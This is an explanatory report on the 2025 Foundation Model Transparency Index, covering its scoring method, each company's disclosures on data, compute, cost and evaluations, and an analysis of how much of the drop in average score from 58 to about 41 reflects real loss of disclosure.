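# The fall in AI developer transparency in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index

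## What the Index counts as transparency and how it scores companies

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much the major AI companies tell the public about the models they build. Researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT published the third edition in December 2025. The 13 companies in it averaged 40.69 points out of 100, down from 58 in May 2024.

A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data and adapted to many uses, such as the models behind chatbots. Most companies offer several at once. The Index team scores each company on a single one, its flagship model. Companies that agree to take part choose theirs in consultation with the team, going by the resources that went into the model, its capabilities and its effect on society. For the third edition the choice dates from May 2025. The scores therefore concern models such as OpenAI's o3, Google's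 Gemini 2.5 and Meta's Llama 4, which appear with the other ten in Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). (CRFM is Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, the home of the Index.)

The team checks each company's disclosures against 100 criteria, called indicators, scores each one 1 or 0, and adds up the results. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2023), in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, took this method from the social sciences, where a composite index such as the United Nations' Human Development Index combines many small measurable facts to represent something too broad to measure directly. Every indicator has equal weight, so publishing a change log counts as much as disclosing the amount of computation used to train the model. A partial disclosure usually scores 0. For example, a company that names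 the type of chip it trained on but not how many it used gets 0 for training hardware.

Transparency in this sense differs from openness, although people often use the words interchangeably. *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), the announcement from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), defines a model as open if its weights are publicly available and a company as transparent if it discloses significant information about its practices. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who downloads them can run the model. But nobody can tell from the weights how much energy the training took, which firms licensed their data to the developer, or what the developer does about misuse. Releasing the weights earns a company one of the Index's 100 points.

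### The 2023 and 2024 editions

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it said in the technical report that it would not disclose the model's size, hardware, training compute or dataset construction. Bommasani and colleagues thought this repeated the pattern of social media, where companies had kept quiet about how they moderated content and shared user data, and serious harm had followed. For the first edition of the Index, published in October 2023, they wrote 100 indicators, used a fixed protocol to search for public information on 10 companies, scored what they found and sent the scores to the companies. All 10 replied, and eight contested some of their scores.

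The average score was 37, and Meta had the highest, at 54. Yet for 82 of the 100 indicators, at least one company had disclosed enough to earn the point. The authors inferred that companies could disclose far more by matching what at least one competitor already disclosed.

For the second edition, in May 2024, the team kept the indicators but changed how it gathered information, asking companies to write transparency reports that set out their disclosures indicator by indicator. Fourteen companies did so. The average score rose to 58 and the top score to 85. Much of that rise came from new information that companies disclosed because they were asked. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that companies published new information on 16.6 indicators on average. For AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer, new information accounted for roughly half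 of their points.

The 2024 reports tracked this by marking whether the disclosure for each indicator was new. In Stanford CRFM's *IBM* (2024), for example, the company gives the size of its training data as 2.5 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and the disclosure is marked as not new because IBM had already published the figure elsewhere. Most of the new information across companies concerned training compute, the enforcement of usage policies, and human labor in making training data. Several companies clarified that they used no such labor. The 2024 average score of 58 therefore partly reflects what companies were willing to publish when asked.

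### The 2025 indicators

The team rewrote most of the indicators for 2025, partly to cover new developments and partly, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), to set a stricter standard under which a disclosure must be useful to earn a point. The indicators still fall into three groups: upstream indicators cover what goes into building a model, model indicators cover the model itself and its release, and downstream indicators cover its use and effects.

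| Group | Indicators | Subjects, with the number of indicators for each |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream | 34 | Data acquisition (12), compute (9), data properties (5), data processing (3), training methods (3), cost and organization (2) |
| Model | 30 | Release (8), risks (5), mitigations (5), model information (4), access (4), capabilities (4) |
| Downstream | 36 | Impact (7), monitoring after deployment (7), usage data (5), downstream mitigations (5), acceptable use policy (5), model behavior policy (4), accountability (3) |

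Training data accounts for 20 indicators and compute for nine, so a company that discloses nothing about either loses 29 points, regardless of what it discloses about its safety testing or usage policies.

Each indicator comes with a question, notes on what earns the point and a sample answer. Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report* shows these alongside the company's 2025 answers and the team's ruling on each. For data size, an upstream indicator, the company has to state how much data it trained on, in suitable units, separately for text, images and so on, and to one significant figure. The number must exclude data the company collected but didn't use in training. IBM answered that it had trained its Granite models on 12 trillion tokens, and got the point.

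To earn the model indicator on risk thresholds, a company must explain which harmful outcomes it scores, how it computes the scores, and what result would lead it to block, delay or change a release. IBM earned the point by replying that it holds back any model that averages below 0.8 on AttaQ, a set of test prompts covering topics such as violence, deception and leaks of personal information. The point does not depend on whether 0.8 is a demanding threshold or whether AttaQ, which IBM itself published, is a demanding test.

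One downstream indicator is the frequency of enforcement. Developers publish acceptable use policies, the rules on what customers may do with a model, and a company earns the point by releasing statistics on how it enforces them, such as counts of violations or of actions taken. IBM wrote that it does not publish such statistics, and the team gave it a 0, one of only five zeros the company received.

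On many indicators, a company can also earn the point by stating that it has nothing to disclose. A company that says it has no whistleblower protection policy, no bug bounty or no body that reviews models before deployment gets the same credit as a company that describes the one it has. IBM earned a point by stating that it uses no mechanism for detecting text generated by its models. On some indicators, the team also gives credit to a company that explains that it lacks the information. IBM earned five of its downstream points by stating that it has no access to figures on how much its customers use the models, for what, or in which products.

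This follows from the Index's aim of measuring what the public can find out, since the absence of a policy is also worth knowing. On the whistleblower indicator, a company that admits it has no protection will outscore a company with excellent protection that never mentions it, so a high score does not show that a company behaves responsibly.

Some scores also depend on small differences in wording. Two indicators concern mitigations, the steps a developer takes in the last phase of training to make a model less harmful. The first covers results measured before and after the mitigations, and the second covers code that would let outsiders repeat the measurement. For both, IBM answered that it does not measure risk beforehand because the untuned model cannot be put through the tests. The team awarded the first point but not the second. Under the scoring notes, the team can accept a statement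 that the company does not mitigate risk "in this way" for the first indicator, but only a statement that it does not mitigate risk at all for the second. IBM does mitigate risk by fine-tuning, as it says two answers earlier, so the first point looks generous.

### From first contact to final score

Wan and colleagues designed the new indicators between January and March 2025, then had outside researchers and the Index's five-member advisory board review them. In late April the team wrote to 23 companies. They left out universities, non-profits and other non-company developers, as well as any developer that had not released a foundation model in 2025.

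Seven companies agreed to write their own reports: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer. They had four weeks, with up to two more on request, to collect answers from their internal teams and clear them for publication. The Index team wrote reports for six more companies that it thought too important to leave out, and did not score the other ten. It picked Anthropic and xAI for their place at the technical frontier, Alibaba and DeepSeek as leading Chinese developers, Midjourney to represent image models, and Mistral to represent Europe.

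For these six team-prepared reports, the researchers searched company websites, code repositories, model cards, papers and filings with regulators. A Chinese-speaking author handled material that Alibaba and DeepSeek had not published in English. These reports can contain only information that is already public, whereas a company writing its own report can disclose new information in it, which affects the scores.

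The team also built an AI agent to search for information on the same six companies. It ran on Anthropic's Claude 4, one of the models being assessed. For each indicator, the agent could run up to 10 web searches, limited to the company's own sites and pages, and could read any PDFs it found. On average, it found relevant information that the researchers had overlooked on 13 indicators per company, and missed information they had found on eight. Nearly all of its advantage was on the model and downstream indicators, where the information is scattered across many pages. On upstream indicators, which require close reading of a few long documents, it added almost nothing and missed more. It also returned material that only looked relevant, so the researchers had to check everything it produced.

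The agent's output included its own score for each indicator, but the team used only the evidence and explanations. Wan and colleagues state that no AI system proposed or determined any published score. Two team members independently made each of the 1,300 scoring decisions, which covered 100 indicators for each of 13 companies. They agreed on 89.4%, compared with about 85% in both earlier editions, and settled the other 138 by discussion. Two people awarding points at random, at the average rate in the final scores, would agree on about half of the decisions. The agreement rate therefore shows that the team applied its rules consistently, but not that an outsider would have made the same decisions.

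In August and September the team sent every company, including the six that had not written reports, its provisional scores. Companies had a week to send a first reply, and many then had long email exchanges and video meetings with the team. On average, companies clarified, corrected or added to their disclosures on 18.9 indicators, and their scores rose by 9.71 points, a large change on a 100-point scale. AI21 Labs gained the most, at 19 points. A few changes came from the team's effort to apply each criterion consistently across companies. The final scores therefore reflect both what a company had published by the spring and how much effort it put into its reply.

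The team then finalized the scores, sent the finished reports to the companies for a last check and released the results on December 9, 2025. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* later published the paper, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2026).

### Conflicts of interest

Several of the researchers have ties to companies they scored, and the 2025 paper lists these ties. Most recently, Kevin Klyman, one of the lead authors, took a job at Google in October 2025. Wan and colleagues state that the team had finalized all scores by then, that Klyman had no part in the project afterward, and that Rishi Bommasani, another lead author, independently reviewed his contributions. Shayne Longpre was an intern at Google in 2022 and 2024. Sayash Kapoor worked at Meta until December 2020. Percy Liang co-founded Together AI, did postdoctoral work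 at Google more than a decade ago, and later consulted for Microsoft, which declined to take part in the 2025 edition. Bommasani has no company ties to declare, but he was one of the 13 independent experts who wrote the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, and the team aligned its 2025 training-data indicators with an EU disclosure template.

CRFM and HAI, the two Stanford institutes behind the Index, have partnerships with many of the scored companies, including Google and IBM. IBM received 95 points, the highest score in the history of the Index. The authors say that these relationships did not affect the methods or the results. Readers can partly check this, because the team publishes each company's answers with its score and a short justification for every indicator, including all 100 for IBM.

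## What the 13 companies disclosed in 2025

IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, which all sell mainly to businesses, scored far higher than the other ten companies in 2025. They averaged 78 points, while the others averaged just under 30. The table lists each company's final score from Wan and colleagues, the model they scored, whether anyone can download its weights, and who wrote the transparency report.

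| Company | Model scored | Weights | Report written by | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | Open | Company | 95 |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | Closed | Company | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | Open | Company | 66 |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | Closed | Index team | 46 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | Closed | Company | 41 |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | Closed | Company | 39 |
| OpenAI | o3 | Closed | Company | 35 |
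| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | Open | Index team | 32 |
| Meta | Llama 4 | Open | Company | 31 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | Open | Index team | 26 |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3 | Closed | Index team | 18 |
| Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | Closed | Index team | 14 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | Closed | Index team | 14 |
| **Average** | | | | **40.69** |

The three high scores pull the average above the median, which is OpenAI's score of 35. The Index team wrote the reports for five of the six lowest-scoring companies. Those companies might have disclosed more if they had written their own.

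### Disclosure by topic

Companies disclosed the least about how they built their models. On average, they earned 9.2 of the 34 upstream points, which cover this, compared with 13.8 of the 30 model points and 17.8 of the 36 downstream points, which cover a model's use and effects. IBM raised the upstream average considerably by earning all 34 points. The median company earned six, and Mistral and Midjourney earned none.

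The companies scored highest on information that customers need anyway. All 13 publish terms of use, a change log and a list of prohibited uses. They earned 69% of the available points for information about a model's release, 69% for acceptable use policies, and 75% for downstream mitigations, such as advice to developers on protecting their products from attack.

The companies scored lowest, 15% on average, on the properties of their training data, which include its size, languages and subject matter, and whether outsiders can see or rebuild it. The next lowest averages were for usage data (25%), compute (26%), impact (29%) and the acquisition of training data (31%). Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI earned no points for model information, which includes size and architecture, according to Stanford CRFM.

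### Training data

IBM and Meta both wrote their own reports, but their answers on training data differ sharply. One indicator covers the five largest public datasets a company used. IBM named four (FineWeb, DCLM-Baseline, StarCoderdata and GitHub Clean) and listed its own web crawls as the fifth. In Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, Meta said it trained Llama 4 on "a mix of publicly available, licensed data" and information from its own products. It gave the number of tokens but named no public datasets, so it scored 0 on this indicator.

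Another indicator covers which firms licensed data to the developer. IBM was the only one of the 13 companies to name its licensors, although journalists have reported many such deals. IBM listed OntoChem, Webhose, IEEE and Scale, and said that it pays three of them a license fee and that its contract with Webhose forbids it to discuss payment. Meta disclosed nothing about its licensors, but it earned points for stating that it trains on users' public Facebook and Instagram posts and on their conversations with its chatbot.

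The public knows even less about DeepSeek's data. According to Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, the company says it trained R1's base model on web pages and e-books. The Index team could not tell whether DeepSeek had gathered the e-books itself or taken them from an existing dataset. DeepSeek also says that it licenses data, but not from whom. When someone asked on the company's GitHub page for the name of its web crawler, nobody replied.

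Some companies with high total scores still left out information about their data. Writer placed second with 72 points but named no public datasets, crawler or licensors, according to Stanford CRFM's *Writer Transparency Report*. Writer also said it does not know how its suppliers pay and protect the people who produce its training data, and that statement was enough to earn the point on this topic. AI21 Labs earned 11 of the 12 points for disclosing how it acquires data, but none of the five for disclosing the data's properties.

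According to Stanford HAI, IBM is the only company that describes its training data in enough detail for outsiders to replicate it. IBM also named an outside auditor, Schellman, with direct access to the data. Still, nobody outside IBM could rebuild the whole dataset, because it includes collections that IBM curated and has not released. The scoring notes require a company to list only the data that outsiders can obtain publicly or from third parties.

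### Compute and environmental impact

IBM and Writer each earned all nine compute points. The other 11 companies earned 12 of a possible 99 points between them, including seven for naming who supplied the computers. Anthropic, OpenAI, Midjourney and Mistral earned none. Wan and colleagues compared the results with estimates from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, and found that companies disclosed the least about the models that probably took the most compute to train.

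Ten companies gave no figures for the energy, carbon emissions or water involved in training: AI21 Labs, Alibaba, Amazon, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. Some companies publish the environmental impact of an average exchange with a model, but most do not say how many exchanges there are, so outsiders cannot work out the total.

Meta reported carbon emissions of 1,999 tons of CO2 equivalent, based on the electricity grids that supplied its data centers. It also reported a figure of zero, which accounts for the renewable energy it matched to all its electricity use. It scored 0 on energy, but a comparison with IBM shows that it came close to earning credit.

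IBM started from 832,102 GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour. It multiplied this by 700 watts per chip and then by 1.3 to cover cooling and other overheads, which gave 757 megawatt-hours. Meta published a total of 7.38 million GPU-hours for two versions of Llama 4 and a power figure of 700 watts, but did not multiply them. The team withheld the point because watts do not measure energy consumption. Multiplying Meta's figures gives roughly 5,200 megawatt-hours, about seven times IBM's figure, so a score of 0 doesn't always mean that the public lacks the information to estimate energy use.

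### The cost of building a model

Only IBM and Writer disclosed what their models cost. Stanford CRFM publishes IBM's breakdown, which puts the total for Granite 3 8B at $10 million:

- $4 million for data processing
- $2 million for trial runs to find good training settings
- $2 million for the final pre-training run, in which the model learns from the bulk of its data
- $2 million for post-training, which shapes the model's behavior, and related experiments

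IBM estimated the cost of compute by multiplying its GPU-hours by an assumed market price of $2.25 an hour. When work such as data processing served several models, it assigned Granite 3 8B a share of the cost based on the model's share of the final pre-training hours. At $2.25 an hour, the 832,102 GPU-hours that IBM reports for training come to about $1.9 million.

The estimate appears to leave out salaries and data licenses, since IBM priced only computing time. The Index's sample answer includes staff and data acquisition. Like most of IBM's compute figures, the estimate is for Granite 3.0, not the later Granite 3.3 that the team scored.

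Writer put its cost at $7–8 million, with about $6 million for compute and $1.5 million for research and development. Wan and colleagues infer that Writer spent about 80% of the money on the final training run, compared with 20% at IBM. But Writer reported 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations for the final run and 3 × 10²⁵ including experiments. By those figures, the final run used only 4% of the total compute, which is hard to reconcile with the 80% estimate. At IBM's hourly price and computing speed, the final run would have cost about $4 million and all of the compute about $100 million.

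A third cost figure, "just $1 million in GPUs", comes from the press release that launched the model in April 2025, Amazon's *Writer releases new adaptive reasoning LLM Palmyra X5 with 1M context window* (2025). The three figures may measure different things. Writer still received the point for cost, but its answer calls for caution when comparing the two companies' economics.

### Usage and impact

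No company published detailed statistics on how much people use its flagship model, but Writer earned all five points for usage data and IBM earned four. They earned some of these points by stating that they lack the figures, so their scores overstate disclosure about usage.

Anthropic went further than most companies by publishing an analysis of a million consumer conversations with Claude and studies of the economic tasks people use the model for. It earned three of the five points, while Google, Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Mistral and xAI earned none. Alibaba, Amazon, Google, Meta, xAI and others also do not explain in their privacy policies whether deleting a user's data on request removes it from the training data.

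For impact, the Index gives companies points for disclosing which products use the model, how many people use them, and which businesses and governments are customers. Alibaba, Amazon, DeepSeek and xAI earned no points here. Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies and civil society groups, reviewed its own list of 13 organizations in 2026. After going through more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports, it similarly described the public data on the impacts of foundation models as "scattered and incomplete".

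### Published results and checkable results

Companies publish many test results, but outsiders can rarely check them. The Index has separate indicators for listing what a company evaluated, publishing the results, and releasing the code and prompts others need to repeat the tests. The table shows how many of the 13 companies earned each point.

| Subject | Lists what it covers | Publishes results | Lets outsiders repeat the tests |
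|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | 7 | 12 | 2 |
| Risks | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| Mitigations | 8 | 3 | 0 |

Every company except Midjourney published capability results, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released what others need to reproduce their results.

None of the 13 companies earned the point for train-test overlap, the amount of test material that also appears in a model's training data. A model trained on a question and its answer may repeat the answer, and its score will then overstate how well it handles new problems. For instance, Meta reported that Llama 4 Maverick, which it trained on about 22 trillion tokens, scored 69.8% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Readers cannot tell how much of that score reflects memory without knowing whether the training data included the questions.

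A developer can estimate the overlap by searching its training data for runs of words from the test. Outsiders usually can't, because they don't have the data. The criterion is strict. A company must report the overlap for every capability test whose results it publishes, so one that reported it for only some tests would also score 0.

Only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested their models for risks before release and published the results at release. Outsiders can reproduce only IBM's results. IBM reported a score for each category of AttaQ, the set of harmful prompts described earlier. The scores range from 0.81 for leaks of personal information to 0.87 for deception, and higher scores are safer. Only these four companies and Amazon named the outside parties they hired to evaluate risks.

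Wan and colleagues credit Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI with publishing evaluations of whether their mitigations work, although IBM got its point without measuring the effect. Anthropic and OpenAI showed how much difference their mitigations make, but neither released the means to repeat the measurement.

### Open weights and transparency

A company can release a model's weights and still disclose little about how it made the model. The five developers of open-weight models averaged 50 and the eight other companies averaged 35, but IBM and AI21 Labs, which averaged 81, pulled up the open-weight average. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, probably the three most influential open-weight developers, averaged 30. Without the three top scorers (IBM, AI21 Labs and Writer), the open-weight developers averaged 29.7 and the closed ones 29.6.

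Releasing a model's weights brings some disclosure with it, because people need to know the model's size and architecture to run it. All five open-weight developers earned at least three of the four points for model information, while six of the eight closed developers earned none. Releasing weights brings less disclosure of information that people don't need to run the model. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba each earned only one of the five points for the properties of their training data, for stating its size. Of the five open-weight developers, only IBM released its training code. DeepSeek earned all its downstream points on two topics, its rules for the model's behavior and its acceptable use policy.

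Meta itself appealed to openness in its answer on the indicator for how much time and compute a model needs to complete a specified task on specified hardware. IBM reported that one Nvidia A100 chip took about 25.6 seconds to generate 128,000 tokens with a Granite model. Stanford CRFM records that Meta replied that its weights are available and "any developer can benchmark inference", and the team gave it a 0. Meta has a point here, since anyone with suitable hardware can run the test.

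## How much of the fall from 58 to 40 is a loss of disclosure

The average score fell by 17 points between the 2024 and 2025 editions, and Stanford HAI announced the result as a decline in transparency. But the Index team changed the questions, the set of companies and the way it gathered answers, so a decline in transparency doesn't follow directly from the lower average. Wan and colleagues acknowledge these changes and add that the companies' flagship models changed too. The fall is about six points among companies that appear in both editions, and about two among those that wrote their own reports both times. Even so, several companies stopped disclosing things they used to disclose, Meta most of all.

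### Which companies the averages cover

Nine companies appear in both editions. The 2024 scores in the table are derived from the 2025 scores and the changes that Wan and colleagues report. For AI21 Labs, Amazon and OpenAI, they are also consistent with the gains over 2023 that Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) report in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1*.

| Company | Model scored in 2024 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change since 2024 |
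|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite | – | 64 | 95 | +31 |
| Writer | Palmyra-X | – | 56 | 72 | +16 |
| Amazon | Titan Text Express | 12 | 41 | 39 | −2 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 | 36 | 51 | 46 | −5 |
| Google | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 40 | 47 | 41 | −6 |
| AI21 Labs | Jurassic-2 | 25 | 75 | 66 | −9 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | 48 | 49 | 35 | −14 |
| Meta | Llama 2 | 54 | 60 | 31 | −29 |
| Mistral | Mistral 7B | – | 55 | 18 | −37 |
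| **Average of the nine** | | | **55.3** | **49.2** | **−6.1** |

By this calculation, the nine companies account for a fall of 6.1 points. The other 11.1 points, almost two-thirds of the total, come from changes in which companies the Index covers. Five developers left the Index after 2024: Adept, Aleph Alpha, Microsoft, Stability AI, and the joint project of BigCode, Hugging Face and ServiceNow, which had the top score of 85. Those five had averaged 62.6. The four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5, and adding them lowered the 2025 average by 8.5 points, about half of the headline fall. None of the four had a 2024 score, so the Index cannot show whether they disclose less than they used to.

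The new companies scored low partly because of how the team selected them. In 2024 the team scored only companies that agreed to write a report. It contacted xAI that year, for example, but did not score it because xAI submitted no report. In 2025 the team scored xAI and five other companies even though they had not written reports. The 2024 average therefore covers only volunteers, while the 2025 average covers seven volunteers and six companies that had not volunteered.

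Because there are only nine companies, their average fall of six points also depends heavily on one or two that had an unusual year. Seven of the nine scored lower, and the median company lost six points. But the seven companies other than Meta and Mistral gained 1.6 points on average, and the eight other than IBM lost 10.8.

Wan and colleagues also describe the 2025 scores as a return to the level of 2023, and the overall averages are close, at 37 in 2023 and 41 in 2025. But the six companies that appear in all three editions averaged 36 in 2023, 54 in 2024 and 43 in 2025, so they have kept some of their earlier gain. Even these scores aren't fully comparable, because the team gathered all the information itself in 2023, while five of the six companies wrote their own reports in 2025.

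### Changed questions

For the 2024 edition, Bommasani and colleagues kept all 100 original indicators so that readers could compare the scores directly, and noted that revisions to the United Nations' Human Development Index had made its editions harder to compare. In 2025 the team gave up most of that comparability to update the indicators. They kept nine unchanged, adapted 36 by rewriting, splitting or merging old ones, and added 55 new ones.

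Identical questions can account for at most nine points of any company's change. At least 20 of the 29 points that Meta lost, and at least 28 of Mistral's 37, must therefore come from questions that differ. Some of those questions still cover much the same ground, so the losses can still reflect a drop in disclosure, but the scores alone don't show how large that drop was.

Many of the indicators became stricter. In 2024 a company could earn a point for any clear description of several capabilities, even an incomplete one. Wan and colleagues thought this too generous, since a statement that a language model can generate text is no use to anyone. A company must now list the capabilities it specifically optimized for in post-training, and seven of the 13 did. The index also added an indicator on train-test overlap and now explicitly requires companies to release code and prompts before an evaluation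 counts as reproducible. These changes help explain why the average for capabilities fell from 89% to 40%, although nearly all the companies still publish capability results.

Merging indicators had a similar effect. Six indicators covered basic facts about a model in 2024, but in 2025 a company had to disclose the model's inputs, outputs, size, components and architecture to earn a single point. A company that disclosed everything except the size would get no credit for the rest.

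Other questions became easier. Companies once had to account for all their data sources, but now they need only name the five largest of each kind. They can also now earn credit for explaining why they lack information, which helps those that rent their computers or sell through other firms. IBM and Writer, the two companies whose scores rose, both earned points this way, so the new rules may have inflated some of the gains as well as some of the losses.

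IBM also benefited from the sample answers, which the team supplied for the first time in 2025. Wan and colleagues observe that almost all of IBM's disclosures follow the samples' format. The information is still public and often valuable, but some of IBM's 31-point gain probably came from knowing what the scorers wanted.

The new questions do not seem impossibly hard. At least one company earned the point on 96 of the 100 indicators in 2024, and IBM by itself earned 95 points in 2025. A stricter standard mostly lowers the scores of companies that give vague or partial answers.

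The cleanest test would be to count the points that the nine companies gained and lost on the nine unchanged indicators. Wan and colleagues compared the companies' answers on these indicators, but published examples of the changes rather than a count.

### Who wrote the reports

Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own reports in 2024, but the Index team wrote their reports in 2025. Reports written by companies averaged 54 points in 2025, while those written by the team averaged 25.

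Wan and colleagues think this is mainly because a company can put unpublished information in its own report. Few companies have any other reason to publish an organization chart, for instance. On 59% of the upstream indicators, only companies that wrote their own reports earned a point, compared with 17% of the model indicators and 22% of the downstream ones. Because IBM wrote its own report and earned every upstream point, the 59% is the share of upstream indicators on which all six reports prepared by the team scored 0.

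But the gap may also reflect which companies decline to write a report. The most secretive companies may be the most likely to decline, and they would score poorly whoever wrote their reports. Wan and colleagues tested for this selection effect with six indicators that depend on something inherently public, such as open weights, terms of use or a change log, which the team could find without a company's help. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 4.6 of the six points, and the others averaged 3.5.

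The companies that did not write reports earned about three-quarters as many points as the others on these six indicators, but less than half as many overall. This suggests that they were somewhat less transparent to begin with and also lost points by not writing a report. Six indicators are too few to estimate how much each factor contributed to the gap.

The 2024 results show roughly how much a report can add to a company's score. Bommasani and colleagues calculated that newly disclosed information raised the average score by 14.2 points that year. A company that wrote a report in 2024 but not in 2025 could plausibly lose that many points without disclosing any less in its ordinary publications. Anthropic lost only five points, but it engaged extensively with the team over its provisional scores, and Wan and colleagues say it is unclear whether its total effort went up or down.

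Mistral lost 37 points, far more than the missing report would normally explain, but its 2024 score shows how many points could depend on a single statement. The 2024 Index had seven indicators on data labor, the human work of writing and labeling training data. Mistral was one of three developers that said they used no data labor from outside their own organizations. Bommasani and colleagues give averages with and without these three developers, which imply that each earned all seven points. Mistral lost 15 upstream points between the two editions, and nearly half of that loss corresponds to this statement, which it did not repeat for its new model. The 2025 Index has only three indicators on human-generated data, so repeating the statement would have recovered at most three of the seven points.

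Without Anthropic and Mistral, the comparison covers seven companies that wrote their own reports in both years. Their average fell only slightly, from 56.0 in 2024 to 54.1 in 2025, although the questions differed between the two years. IBM and Writer together gained 47 points, while the other five together lost 60.

Small changes in any one company's score are also hard to interpret, because companies could gain points by replying to their provisional scores. AI21 Labs gained 19 points this way, and without them its score would have fallen by 28 points instead of nine. Amazon, Anthropic and Google each lost between two and six points, which is less than the average gain of 9.71 points from such replies.

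The scoring adds some noise. OpenAI wrote that it trains on publicly available information from the internet, information from third-party partners, and information that its users, trainers and researchers provide or generate. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* scored this 0 because it found the methods unclear. Meta earned the point for describing a mix of publicly available data, licensed data and information from its own products, though OpenAI's answer looks at least as informative.

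### Information that companies stopped disclosing

The strongest evidence of a real loss comes from the answers, in which companies disclosed less about their newer models than they had about older ones. They did not withdraw what they had already published.

Training compute is a clear case of lost disclosure. Wan and colleagues say the compute indicators are largely unchanged, except that they distinguish more sharply between the final training run and earlier experiments. In 2024, six companies published new information about their training compute and four about their energy use. In 2025, only IBM and Writer disclosed either. Some of the companies that answered in 2024 had left the Index, but AI21 Labs, which also answered in 2024, was still in it and disclosed neither.

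For Jurassic-2, its 2024 flagship, AI21 Labs disclosed:

- 1.2 trillion tokens of training data
- 6 × 10²³ operations of training compute
- 570,000 to 760,000 kilowatt-hours of energy
- 200 to 300 tons of carbon emissions

It gave none of these figures for Jamba 1.6 and referred readers to its cloud providers' sustainability programs for information on environmental impact. It also became vaguer about its hardware. In 2024 it reported using 768 Nvidia A100 chips and 2,048 of Google's TPU v4 chips, while in 2025 it reported about 1,500 processors, roughly 60% of them from Nvidia. That change did not affect its score, so the Index can understate losses of disclosure as well as exaggerate them.

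Among the large companies, Meta's loss of disclosure is the best documented. Meta wrote its own report in both years, so a change of author cannot explain its fall. It lost eight upstream points, 13 model points and eight downstream points. Meta published a detailed technical report for Llama 2 in 2023 but none for Llama 4. The Llama 2 report set out three categories of content that Meta wanted the model to avoid: illicit and criminal activities, hateful and harmful activities, and unqualified advice on subjects such as medicine. Wan and colleagues found no similar disclosure for Llama 4. Meta also stopped disclosing the instructions it gives to people who create training data, and the stages of training and their objectives.

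Strict scoring accounts for some of Meta's loss. In 2024 Meta disclosed using 16,000 A100 chips. For Llama 4 it gave the type of chip and the total GPU-hours, but not the number of chips. Stanford CRFM shows that Meta got a 0 on five compute and energy indicators for which it offered its GPU-hours, because the answer was in the wrong units or lacked a detail such as the number of days. Even with all five points, Meta would have scored 36, which is 24 points below its 2024 score.

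Meta's place in the rankings supports the same conclusion. A change of questions affects rankings less than scores, because every company in an edition answers the same ones. Among the six companies in all three editions, Meta ranked first in 2023 and OpenAI second. In 2025 Meta was last and OpenAI second to last, while AI21 Labs had risen from fifth to first. New questions can favor some companies over others, but a generally stricter standard would not by itself reverse the order.

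OpenAI's losses are harder to assess. It named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider in 2024 but did not name one in 2025. It also disclosed less about how it enforces its usage policies. The document on GPT-4 that OpenAI cited in 2024 described human reviewers, automated classifiers, and penalties ranging from warnings to bans. The equivalent document for o3 mentions only that the model can refuse to use its image generator when a request may break the rules. OpenAI may well enforce its policies much as before, but readers can't tell from the newer document.

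For o3, OpenAI also left blank the indicators on data size, training compute, hardware and energy. It had already withheld such details for GPT-4, so most of this is not a new loss.

The losses at Amazon and Google look smaller. In 2024 Amazon said it would notify customers of new versions of its Titan models and give them time to switch. In 2025 it said it does not disclose its versioning protocols for the Nova models, although its Bedrock cloud service labels each model with its life-cycle stage. Google published the model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5 only after a significant delay, which drew scrutiny from British lawmakers, according to Stanford HAI.

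Mistral changed its strategy. The team scored it in 2024 on Mistral 7B, whose weights anyone could download, and in 2025 on Mistral Medium 3, whose weights are closed. Outsiders can examine much less of the newer model. But Wan and colleagues point out that several companies release other models on different terms from their flagships, so scoring a single model can make a company's whole approach look more closed or more open than it is.

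There were also gains beyond those at IBM and Writer. Wan and colleagues cite an earlier count of 16 companies that had made safety commitments to the Biden administration, 11 of which had published nothing by the end of 2024 about how they protect their model weights from theft. In the 2025 Index, eight of the 13 companies disclosed such measures, some for the first time because the Index team asked.

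## Why companies withhold information and what could change it

Fewer companies now agree to take part in the Index. Stanford CRFM reports that 14 of the 19 companies it contacted in 2024 (74%) wrote transparency reports, compared with seven of 23 (30%) in 2025. The team contacted a different set of companies each year, which may explain part of the drop. But the seven that wrote reports in 2025 had all done so in 2024 too, so half of the 2024 participants did not return. At least four of those that dropped out (Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and Stability AI) had been invited again.

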